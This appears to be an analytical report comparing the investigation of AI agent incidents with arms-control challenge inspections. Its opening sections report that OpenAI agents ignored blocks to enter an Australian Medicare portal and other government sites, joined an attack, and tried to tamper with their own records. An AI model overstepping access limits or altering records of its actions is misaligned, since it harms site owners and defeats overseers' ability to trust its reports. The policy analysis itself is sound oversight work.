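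Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it during a review of old agent runs that began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company told no one in Australia for another 29 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government documents. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at 2.42am on 10 September, and staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

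Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency. Unlike METR, the investigators had control of the system the agent had entered, so Services Australia could search its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI's email described. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach. Australia could investigate that without anyone's permission.

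It needed OpenAI for everything else, because the portal's logs could not show why the agent had ignored the blocks, or which other Australian sites OpenAI's agents had entered without leaving an obvious trace. The Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team on 16 September, then helped arrange a call with its security staff in San Francisco for the following week. In late September ministers mentioned three other websites and said the agent's contact with them seemed normal. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five government sites.

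An Australian parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying anyone. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had looked for similar cases in Australian government systems and found none, a claim the committee had little means of checking.

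Criminal law did not give investigators access to the company either. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed an offence. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also describes the breach as lawful under current rules. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents.

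The public record is this detailed mainly because of pressure inside Australia. A senator asked for the government's correspondence, and the minister released almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. The documents also show that Australian officials had their own reasons for discretion. On 18 September a ministerial staffer noticed that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents and wondered whether it would disclose this one next. The security chief at Services Australia later replied that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The breach could have stayed quiet for longer under a treaty that left disclosure to the affected state and the developer.

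In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. It plans to legislate in 2027 to make companies report incidents and to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A reporting duty with a short deadline would deal with the 29-day delay, but it would not help with breaches that the company has failed to notice. A government hotline like the one the United States and China are planning would not help with those either, since the US government could pass on only what OpenAI had told it.

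### Speed on the developer's terms

The best argument for voluntary access is how quickly METR and Redwood got it. They were at OpenAI's premises eight days after its first public statement, and they published four weeks after that. Under the mine-ban treaty's timetable, up to 59 days can pass before the first inspector arrives. The EU's AI Office had legal powers from 2 August and, as far as outsiders know, was still asking for information in October. A state inspector would probably not have obtained 1,300 transcripts in the first month against the company's wishes.

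In the Medicare case, however, relying on the developer was slow. One possible reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, whereas in Australia nobody else knew. More innocent possible explanations are that the Medicare breach was much less serious and that OpenAI was working through an enormous backlog of records, which eventually led it to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but a system that depends on developers to disclose breaches will always be weakest when the victim hasn't noticed anything.

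METR's report also drew complaints that OpenAI had too much control over it. On the forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter argued that the investigation should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, required by law if necessary. Another commenter objected to the small team and the narrow list of questions.

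METR acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them apart from the removals noted in the report.

The findings give some reason to believe METR. It reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had tried to tamper with their own records, which a company would hardly choose to publicise. OpenAI also widened the access when METR asked. The objection has much more force for the questions that no outsider got to ask, such as whether the safeguards were adequate and whether staff should have stopped the tests in June. These are the first things a regulator would want to know, and a developer has obvious reasons to leave them out.

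METR wants outside investigators to have more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it argues that outside experts should lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Australia has no power to demand this from a company in California, but the Commission might if the act turns out to cover internal models.

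A regulator with legal powers would still need cooperation. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, free of charge, and needed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had assembled the data. To do without that help, a regulator would need its own budget and experts, and even then it would probably have to ask the company what the records meant. Legal powers are most useful when a developer will no longer cooperate voluntarily. A regulator can use them to stop the developer from deleting evidence, investigate a wider range of questions and remove the developer's right to edit the findings.

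The Commission's dealings with OpenAI have followed roughly that order so far, from voluntary disclosures to formal requests. The next step would be an evaluation under Article 92. The obvious request would be for access to the model that OpenAI has withheld, and the Commission's response to a refusal would show whether it is willing to fine a developer over a model that was never put on sale.

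## Why has no state requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection?

The European Commission has had its enforcement powers over AI models for only a few months, so nobody knows yet how willing it will be to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much longer record. Since 1997, any party to the convention (there are now 193) has had the right to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused party has no legal right to refuse. No party has ever requested one, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty, confirmed in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

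There appears to be no public report of a request since then, although governments have alleged chemical weapons use. At the parties' annual conference in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Britain wanted the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, and asked Sudan to complete its national investigation.

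### The procedure with the clock running

A state that suspects another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention can begin by requesting clarification under Article IX. It can send its questions directly or through the Executive Council, a group of 41 parties that oversees compliance. Either way, the other state has ten days to reply. The Council must forward the questions and the reply within 24 hours of receiving each. If the reply is inadequate, the requesting state can ask for more, and the Council can have experts examine the available information. After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner in urgent cases, the state can ask for a special session of the Conference, where all the parties sit.

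Parties disagree about whether a state must take these steps before requesting an inspection. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts that China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must. The EU disagrees, and its position is stronger. Under Article IX, parties should try consultation first "whenever possible", but they expressly keep the right to request an inspection. The negotiators had also weakened an earlier draft that made consultation compulsory.

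A state requesting an inspection sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The request must name the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of site, and the rules that state may have broken. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

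The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, must vote against the inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

The OPCW's Council would probably not block an inspection requested by a Western government. In November 2026, the Russian ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that a group of states with shared military and political interests held more than a third of the Council's seats, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. If he is right, the group has at least 14 seats, and the other 27 members could not stop an inspection even if they all voted against it.

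Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contains the rest of the timetable. The table shows the deadlines for a site that the inspected party has never declared.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The Director-General sends the inspected party the request and the site's location |
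| 12 hours after landing | The inspected party starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The inspected party accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after landing | The inspectors have reached the perimeter, where they can watch the exits and take samples |
| 108 hours after landing | The inspected party has given them access inside |
| 84 hours on site | The inspection ends, unless the inspected party agrees to extend it |
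| 72 hours after the inspectors return to base | They submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected party receives the draft final report |

If the inspected party used all the time allowed, the inspectors would finish about eight days after landing. The mine-ban treaty's procedure is much slower. The party has less room for delay at declared facilities. Inspectors must reach most of them within 24 hours and enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

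An uncooperative government could waste the most time by disputing the perimeter. Greengarden expects that Syria, for example, would have proposed a narrower one, but Part X requires any alternative to include the whole requested area. A government could still propose a wider perimeter to keep inspectors further from the buildings that interest them. If the two sides can't agree within 72 hours, the government's proposal becomes the final perimeter, but the government must still give inspectors access inside the requested one.

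Meanwhile the inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This may not matter much when the evidence is a nerve agent production line, but someone could carry a hard drive out of a data centre.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the inspected party remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and have the inspectors pick buildings at random instead of searching them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. An AI treaty could not copy this list unchanged, because the evidence would probably be on the computers.

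The accuser can send an observer if the inspected party agrees, and the final report records any refusal. The report is due within 30 days and goes to every party. The Council then considers whether the inspected party broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council must consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

At least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections by 2002, according to Tucker (2002) in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. British officials concluded from theirs that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. However, the trials were small, with about ten inspectors and a willing host, and a real inspection of a large chemical plant might need many more people.

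Preparations for a challenge inspection are also incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. These gaps could slow the first inspection, but they do little to explain why no state has requested one.

### Iran

In 2000, soon after the treaty took effect, the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and had several thousand metric tons of chemical agent, according to Greengarden. Iran denied breaking the treaty. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, called challenge inspections an "indispensable tool" and objected to parties that portrayed them as an abuse of political power, but the United States still did not request one.

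Sixteen years later, in November 2018, the United States made similar accusations. Its ambassador Kenneth Ward told an OPCW meeting that Iran had failed to declare a facility for filling aerial bombs and was trying to obtain banned munitions, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). Inspectors could have looked for the facility if the United States knew where it was and it was still standing.

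Jonathan Tucker, the American chemical weapons specialist who edited the 2002 study, suggested that the United States might not have wanted to reveal the intelligence behind its claims. The worry is reasonable, because the Director-General passes the request on to the accused government. If the information came from someone inside an Iranian weapons programme, a detailed request might help Iran identify the source.

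Cuba was also reluctant to request an inspection, and did not do so when it accused the United States of breaking the convention at the US base at Guantanamo Bay.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack that the American government said had killed more than 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014, but chemical attacks continued. In April 2018 the OPCW still could not verify that Syria's original declaration was accurate, which is the kind of doubt challenge inspections were meant to resolve.

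On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the town of Douma. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to chemical weapons. One was a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it twice, under a special decision of the Council, and found nothing inconsistent with the treaty. Paul Walker, of the environmental organisation Green Cross, asked why governments that knew enough to bomb these sites had not requested a challenge inspection.

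Greengarden, then a law student, argued in 2020 that states should have requested a challenge inspection in Syria, and that it was not too late to do so. Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first Barzah visit, partly because it had postponed the visit on security grounds. Under a challenge inspection, it might have had only 12 hours' warning, and it would have had to record the vehicles leaving the site.

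He also went through the reasons why a government might hesitate:

- Syria might refuse entry, even though this would be illegal.
- It might demand an inspection of its accuser in return.
- The accuser might have to reveal intelligence.
- If the inspectors found nothing, President Assad could claim that they had cleared him.

His answer on intelligence is fairly persuasive, since victims had posted thousands of videos of the attacks. He also points out that nothing in the treaty would prevent a second request if the first inspection found nothing. But the accusers would already have suffered a public defeat, and a second request would be harder to justify.

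His answer on retaliation is weaker. He suggests that several states could request the inspection together, and expects the Council to block a Syrian counter-request as frivolous. But the voting rule for stopping an inspection would protect Syria's request as much as theirs, because the inspection would go ahead if as few as 11 members declined to vote against it. He also has little answer to an outright refusal, which he thinks is fairly likely and expects would damage the whole procedure.

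Evidence that emerged after Assad's fall in December 2024 supports part of Greengarden's case. The OPCW (2026) describes a visit to a site with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. In August 2026 the new authorities and the OPCW destroyed 42 munitions left over from Assad's programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. So there was probably something for inspectors to find in 2018. They might not have found it, because a request would have had to name the right site, and the information about the undeclared items came from the old regime's own weapons experts in August 2025.

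### What states did instead

By 2018 the OPCW had ways to investigate in Syria without a challenge inspection. In 2014 it had set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used, but not who had used them. The mission set out for Syria five days after the Douma attack, but security problems kept it out of the town for almost a week after it reached the country. In March 2019 it reported that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine.

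This procedure was much easier to start. No government had to make a formal accusation or hand over intelligence, and there was no 12-hour vote. The Council had a modest role. The OPCW (2026) recalls a February 2015 decision in which the Council noted the Director-General's plan to include the mission's reports in his monthly updates. Syria could cooperate without much immediate risk because the mission had no mandate to blame it.

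Governments first tried to fill the gap left by that restriction through the United Nations. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible for the attacks. After the team blamed Syria, Russia vetoed the team's renewal. In 2018 the parties to the chemical weapons treaty voted to give the job to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

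The team could work from witnesses, samples and documents without searching Syrian military sites. In its first report, in April 2020, it blamed Assad's government for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The parties then demanded that Syria declare the facilities involved, and in 2021 they suspended its voting rights in the organisation. The team's fifth report came in January 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

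The substitutes therefore produced findings and a penalty, which the challenge procedure has never done. But they mostly dealt with attacks that had already happened. Neither the mission nor the team could inspect an undeclared warehouse at 12 hours' notice, so Syria could keep some weapons hidden even as the OPCW reported on its use of others.

Ukraine has invited the OPCW to examine evidence on its own side of the front. Germany (2026) told the Council that reports from three of these technical assistance visits had confirmed the use of riot control agents on Ukrainian positions. The treaty bans these agents, which include tear gas, as a method of warfare. Germany had no reasonable doubt that Russia was responsible, but wanted the OPCW to say so officially. A state under attack can invite inspectors without asking its enemy for access, though the inspectors will not see the enemy's stockpiles.

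### The questions about Navalny

In August 2020 a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He was flown to Germany for treatment, and that October the OPCW confirmed Germany's finding that the poison was a Novichok. A year later 45 states formally questioned Russia about its handling of the case. Russia had ten days to answer (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). The states used the mildest formal step, a direct clarification request under Article IX, paragraph 2, as HSToday noted.

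The Russian Foreign Ministry (2021) said that it answered in two days and included its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The four countries replied briefly. According to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021), Sweden referred questions about the chemical's formula to Germany, and France said that opening a credible inquiry was Russia's responsibility. Both sides used the procedure on time but learned little from each other.

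The 45 states also asked why Russia had not accepted the OPCW's standard terms for a technical assistance visit. Russia had requested the visit but then disagreed with the OPCW over how it should work. Voluntary missions are easy to start partly because the host can negotiate the terms, but this is a serious weakness when the host is suspected of a violation.

In a challenge inspection, Russia would have had no right to bargain over whether inspectors could come, but the accusers would still have had to name a site to inspect. The best evidence of the poisoning was in samples taken from Navalny in Germany. To find out where the poison came from, they would have had to pick a Russian laboratory or storage site that still held something incriminating a year later. This is probably a large part of why they asked questions instead.

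Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. On 5 March 2026 they sent Russia a new clarification request, this time through the Executive Council. They asked how Navalny had received the toxin, what Russia had done to identify those responsible, how long it had run an epibatidine weapons programme, and why it had not declared the programme (France, 2026).

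Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline. The day before, Tarabrin had suggested to the Council that someone might have added the toxin to the samples in the West, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results* (2026). He also argued that toxins belong solely under the biological weapons treaty, as Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reported.

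The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, exactly 60 days after the original request. At that point, the accusers could ask for a special session of the Conference. There is no public sign that they then requested a special session or an inspection.

### The explanations and the 2002 warning

The OPCW says the treaty's negotiators designed challenge inspections for a different security environment, and that states have preferred other missions because of the nature of today's threats. This explanation fits Syria and Ukraine, where people had already used chemicals and there were victims to interview. It doesn't fit Iran, where the United States alleged hidden stocks and an undeclared facility. A mission investigating past attacks could not have checked those claims.

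Fear of exposing intelligence may explain Iran better, but it explains Syria in 2018 poorly. The United States, Britain and France had already revealed which Syrian sites they suspected by bombing them. A request to inspect the ruins would have revealed little more about the locations, though it might still have exposed how the three governments found them.

The fear of finding nothing applies to all three cases. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law whom Greengarden quotes, warned that an inspection might "declare the 'innocence'" of a state that others still suspected. Accusers can avoid this risk by not requesting an inspection, and can still repeat the accusation for years, as the United States did with Iran. Asada and Tucker also expected states to worry about retaliation. That worry could also apply to all three cases, but governments rarely admit to it and outsiders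 would find it difficult to test.

None of these explanations depends on the stop vote, which should have made requests easier. The negotiators largely kept other governments from blocking an inspection, but they could not remove the political consequences for the government that requests one.

Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts feared challenge inspections would lose all political credibility, and so their power to deter violations, unless a state requested one soon. He added, in a passage Greengarden quotes, that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged it would become and the more proof an accuser would need.

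The first part of this has proved true. A request in 2002 would have been the first in the treaty's five years, while one in late 2026 would be the first in 29, and every government would see it as a major escalation. By 2018 three of the treaty's strongest supporters had launched missile strikes without first requesting a challenge inspection, and in 2026 five governments with laboratory evidence of a poisoning apparently did no more than ask questions.

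It is harder to show that disuse itself made states reluctant to request an inspection. Tucker already listed intelligence, retaliation and political calculation as obstacles when the treaty was five years old, and Greengarden responded to much the same objections in 2020. Using the procedure early against a minor target might have made it seem more normal but would not have removed those objections.

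The claim about deterrence is also only partly supported. Syria joined the treaty, kept some of its chemical weapons and used them on its own people, so the threat of a challenge inspection didn't deter Assad. But he was fighting for survival in a civil war, and might have ignored the threat even if other states had requested such inspections every year. Nobody can tell how many other governments, if any, the threat has deterred.

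The OPCW still prepares for a request. In December 2024, 16 people attended its workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and in May 2025, 13 inspectors practised with live chemical agents.

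## Which other challenge procedures have been used, and how often?

No government has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, but governments have often used some other procedures. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of short-notice visits to each other's nuclear missile sites, and European and North American states have used the Moscow Mechanism, a human rights procedure, 18 times. Governments have almost never used several other procedures.

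| Procedure | Who can start it | Vote needed | Can the state concerned refuse? | Recorded use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA's Director General; a state can also ask for one at home | None for the request; the IAEA's board votes if it wants to demand access | Not lawfully, once the board demands access | Romania (1992), North Korea (1993) | Romania's breach confirmed; North Korea refused |
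| Biological weapons treaty: consultative meeting | Any party | None to meet; consensus for a finding | No visit to refuse | Cuba (1997), Russia (2022) | No agreed finding |
| Biological weapons treaty: Security Council complaint | Any party | Approval vote, with a veto | Not lawfully, if the Council investigates | Russia (2022) | Council declined to investigate |
| Mine-ban treaty: fact-finding mission | Any party, through a meeting of the parties | Approval vote, by majority | Not lawfully, but it can protect sensitive areas | No known mission | None |
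| Nuclear test ban treaty: on-site inspection | Any party | Approval vote, 30 of 51 | Not lawfully | None; treaty not in force | None |
| INF Treaty: short-notice inspection | Either side | None, within a yearly quota | No | 105 by each side to June 1994 | Ended on schedule in 2001 |
| New START: short-notice inspection | Either side | None, within a yearly quota | Only on narrow grounds | 328 by both sides to April 2020 | Russia barred inspectors in 2022 |
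| Vienna Document: inspection of a military area | Any participating state | None, within a yearly quota | Only once the quota is full | Regular until 2020 | Less use as relations with Russia worsened |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member | None; the Secretary-General decides | Yes | Several in the 1980s, two in 1992, Syria in 2013 | Sarin use confirmed in Syria; nobody blamed |
| Moscow Mechanism | A group of states, or one state on its own territory | None | It can keep experts out, but cannot stop their report | 18 to May 2026 | Public reports, no penalties |

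### Visits within a quota

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make short-notice inspections without giving a reason, up to a yearly quota. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the quota as 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five.

The United States and the Soviet Union each used all 60 of their INF quota inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The Federation also reported that each side had made 105 by June 1994, the full quota for six years. Other types of INF inspection were less even, because the Soviet Union had declared 133 facilities and the United States only 31. Over 13 years, the United States made 851 inspections of all types, and the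 Soviet Union and its successors made 540.

A short-notice team had at most ten inspectors. The host had to get them to the site within nine hours, and they could stay for up to 24 hours. They wrote their report before leaving, and the chiefs of both the American and Soviet teams signed it.

The inspectors' hardest job was to tell two Soviet missiles apart while they were sealed in canisters. The SS-20 was banned, but the longer-range SS-25 was legal, and the Soviet Union was moving SS-25s into old SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might have an SS-20 inside. Since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, the two sides agreed that inspectors could measure the neutrons coming through the canister wall to check which missile it held.

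A special team had taken benchmark readings from both missiles in the summer of 1989. If a new reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings showed. The Soviet Union could therefore keep nearly all its canisters closed while the Americans could still check what they held.

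These were routine inspections despite the short notice, and the teams went only to declared or formerly declared sites. The inspections ended in May 2001, although the ban on the missiles was permanent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it no longer had the right to send inspectors. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Its predecessor had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that some of the new inspections covered what had previously taken two. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both countries used all 18 in the first year. It also reported that Rose Gottemoeller, an American official, said the United States would announce an inspection a day or so after Russia announced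 one.

The official table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that by October 2012, with about four months left in the treaty year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections for that year and Russia 12. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives a total of 328 inspections, with none after 1 April 2020. The two countries' combined quotas for the first nine years add up to 324, so they must have used almost all of them.

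New START inspections stopped because of the pandemic and did not restart because of politics. The United States and Russia had discussed resuming them since mid-2021 without agreeing. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos 2022) reports that Russia prohibited inspections of its sites in August 2022, complaining that the United States had tried to conduct one without prior notice and while issues remained unresolved. Russia also cited difficulties in getting its own inspectors to American facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

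The United States declared Russia non-compliant with New START in early 2023, and Russia suspended the treaty that February. Russia promised to respect the limits on weapons and to keep announcing missile launches, so it was willing to keep some arms control without inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, who thought the treaty was suspended "because relations are bad". Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

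The Vienna Document, a political agreement among the 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), applies a similar idea to conventional forces in Europe and Central Asia. A state that receives a request to inspect a military area must answer within 24 hours, and the inspectors can arrive 36 hours after the request. But no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year, so if a dozen neighbours are worried about the same army, most of them will have to rely on another state's report.

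The document also lets a state demand an explanation for unusual military activity. Ukraine did this in February 2022, when Russian troops were massing near its border. Russia did not attend the meeting Ukraine then called, and invaded days later.

### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA's version of a challenge inspection is called a special inspection. The agency must consult the state first, but there is no fixed notice period, as a British minister told Parliament in December 1992 (Hansard, 1992). If the IAEA's board considers action "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without delay.

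Heinonen (2010), who had run the IAEA department responsible for special inspections, writes in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the agency had attempted only two, in Romania and North Korea. However, the Los Angeles Times, in *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, counted about half a dozen in the 20 years before the article, all before the Romania and North Korea cases. The counts might differ because safeguards agreements also use "special inspection" for visits to check a special report that a state has filed itself.

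Romania filed such a report on 29 April 1992, when its new government asked the IAEA for an inspection and told it that the previous regime had conducted secret reprocessing experiments. By 17 June the Director General, Hans Blix, had told the board that the experiments took place in December 1985 and produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, far less than the kilograms needed for a bomb. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) records that the board thanked Romania for coming forward and reported the breach to the Security Council for information only.

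That leaves North Korea as the only well-documented case in which the IAEA demanded a special inspection against a government's wishes. North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that its plutonium and nuclear waste did not match the declaration. Their analysis suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had admitted. They wanted to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, where samples might help explain the discrepancy.

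Blix formally requested access on 9 February 1993. North Korea offered to keep discussing the discrepancies but would not open the sites. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) contains Blix's account of what followed:

- On 25 February the board declared access "essential and urgent".
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
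- On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council.
- On 8 April the IAEA offered to consider arrangements to protect any military secrets at the two sites. North Korea refused again two weeks later.
- On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply.
- On 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect.

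The finding of non-compliance came 51 days after the request, which is quick for an international body. The refusal was enough to support it, so nobody had to prove what was at the waste sites. But the finding did not give the inspectors access. In August 1993 North Korea delayed their visas and then let them do only part of their routine work, and talks in Pyongyang that September made no progress.

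To work out how much plutonium North Korea might have made, the IAEA needed to know whether the country's reactor still held its original fuel. In May 1994, 15 months after the request, North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from checking this, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The IAEA's board suspended most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

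A deal between North Korea and the United States in October 1994 froze the reactor and kept inspectors in the country to monitor it. The inspectors still did not get the history of the nuclear program they had asked for. Seventeen rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main questions, and on 27 December 2002, after the deal had broken down, North Korea ordered the inspectors out. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

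The IAEA has been reluctant to repeat the experience. Its board had said in the early 1990s that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". Heinonen argued that this meant using them whenever they were needed, even if the need was rare. He called for one at a bombed site in Syria where inspectors had found uranium particles. The IAEA did not invoke the procedure, and in 2011 the board declared Syria non-compliant without it.

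Iran may be a similar case. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed, and the IAEA does not know how much of Iran's highly enriched uranium has survived. There appears to be no public report that the IAEA has requested a special inspection.

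Iran has for now declined to discuss resuming inspections, citing the security situation. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* reported that inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power station. A special inspection would add little while Iran refuses the ordinary inspections it has already agreed to.

### Procedures that depend on a vote

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. According to *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997), government experts examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and in 1994 the European Union proposed including short-notice inspections and investigations of alleged use in a new agreement. Negotiations on the agreement collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A party with a complaint can call a meeting of the other parties or go to the Security Council.

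Cuba called such a meeting in 1997. It alleged that an American aircraft crossing the island had released an insect that attacks crops. The United States said the plane had only made smoke to signal its position. The parties met in Geneva that August. In December, the chair concluded that they could not reach a definitive answer, partly because the question was technically complex and too much time had passed.

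The next formal meeting took place in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. The parties again failed to agree on a finding. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under the treaty and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

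Fact-finding under the mine-ban treaty also needs an approval vote. No mission is known to have gone out, even though some accusations would have suited one. In 2025, for example, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border and took the accusation to the other parties. Investigators could have dug up the mines and tried to establish their age.

The nuclear test ban treaty has a more detailed inspection procedure that nobody can use yet. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force because some of the states that must ratify it have not. If it were in force, any party could request an inspection based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or its own national technical means. A 51-member council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs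 of an explosion, and the inspected state could not lawfully refuse.

### Investigations without a vote

The OSCE normally decides by consensus, but the Moscow Mechanism, agreed in 1991, is an exception. A state can ask another to invite independent human rights experts. If that state doesn't, the requesting state can have experts appointed anyway with the support of five others. In especially serious cases, it can skip the request with the support of nine others.

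The process can be fast, as it was in Georgia's case in 2026. On 29 January, a group of states invoked the mechanism to examine how Georgia had kept its OSCE commitments since spring 2024. News reports put the number of states at 24, but *Human dimension mechanism* lists 23. That document comes from ODIHR, the OSCE human rights office that supports the missions and keeps the list of experts. Either number is more than twice what the mechanism requires, even for the most serious cases.

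The mission did not need Georgia's consent, according to DFWatch's *OSCE deploys rare ‘Moscow mechanism’ against Georgia* (2026). Georgia could choose one of the experts from ODIHR's list, which gave it some influence over the mission. According to Caucasus Watch's *OSCE Activates the Moscow Mechanism* (2026), the speaker of Georgia's parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, dismissed the move, saying the other states could activate whatever mechanism they wanted.

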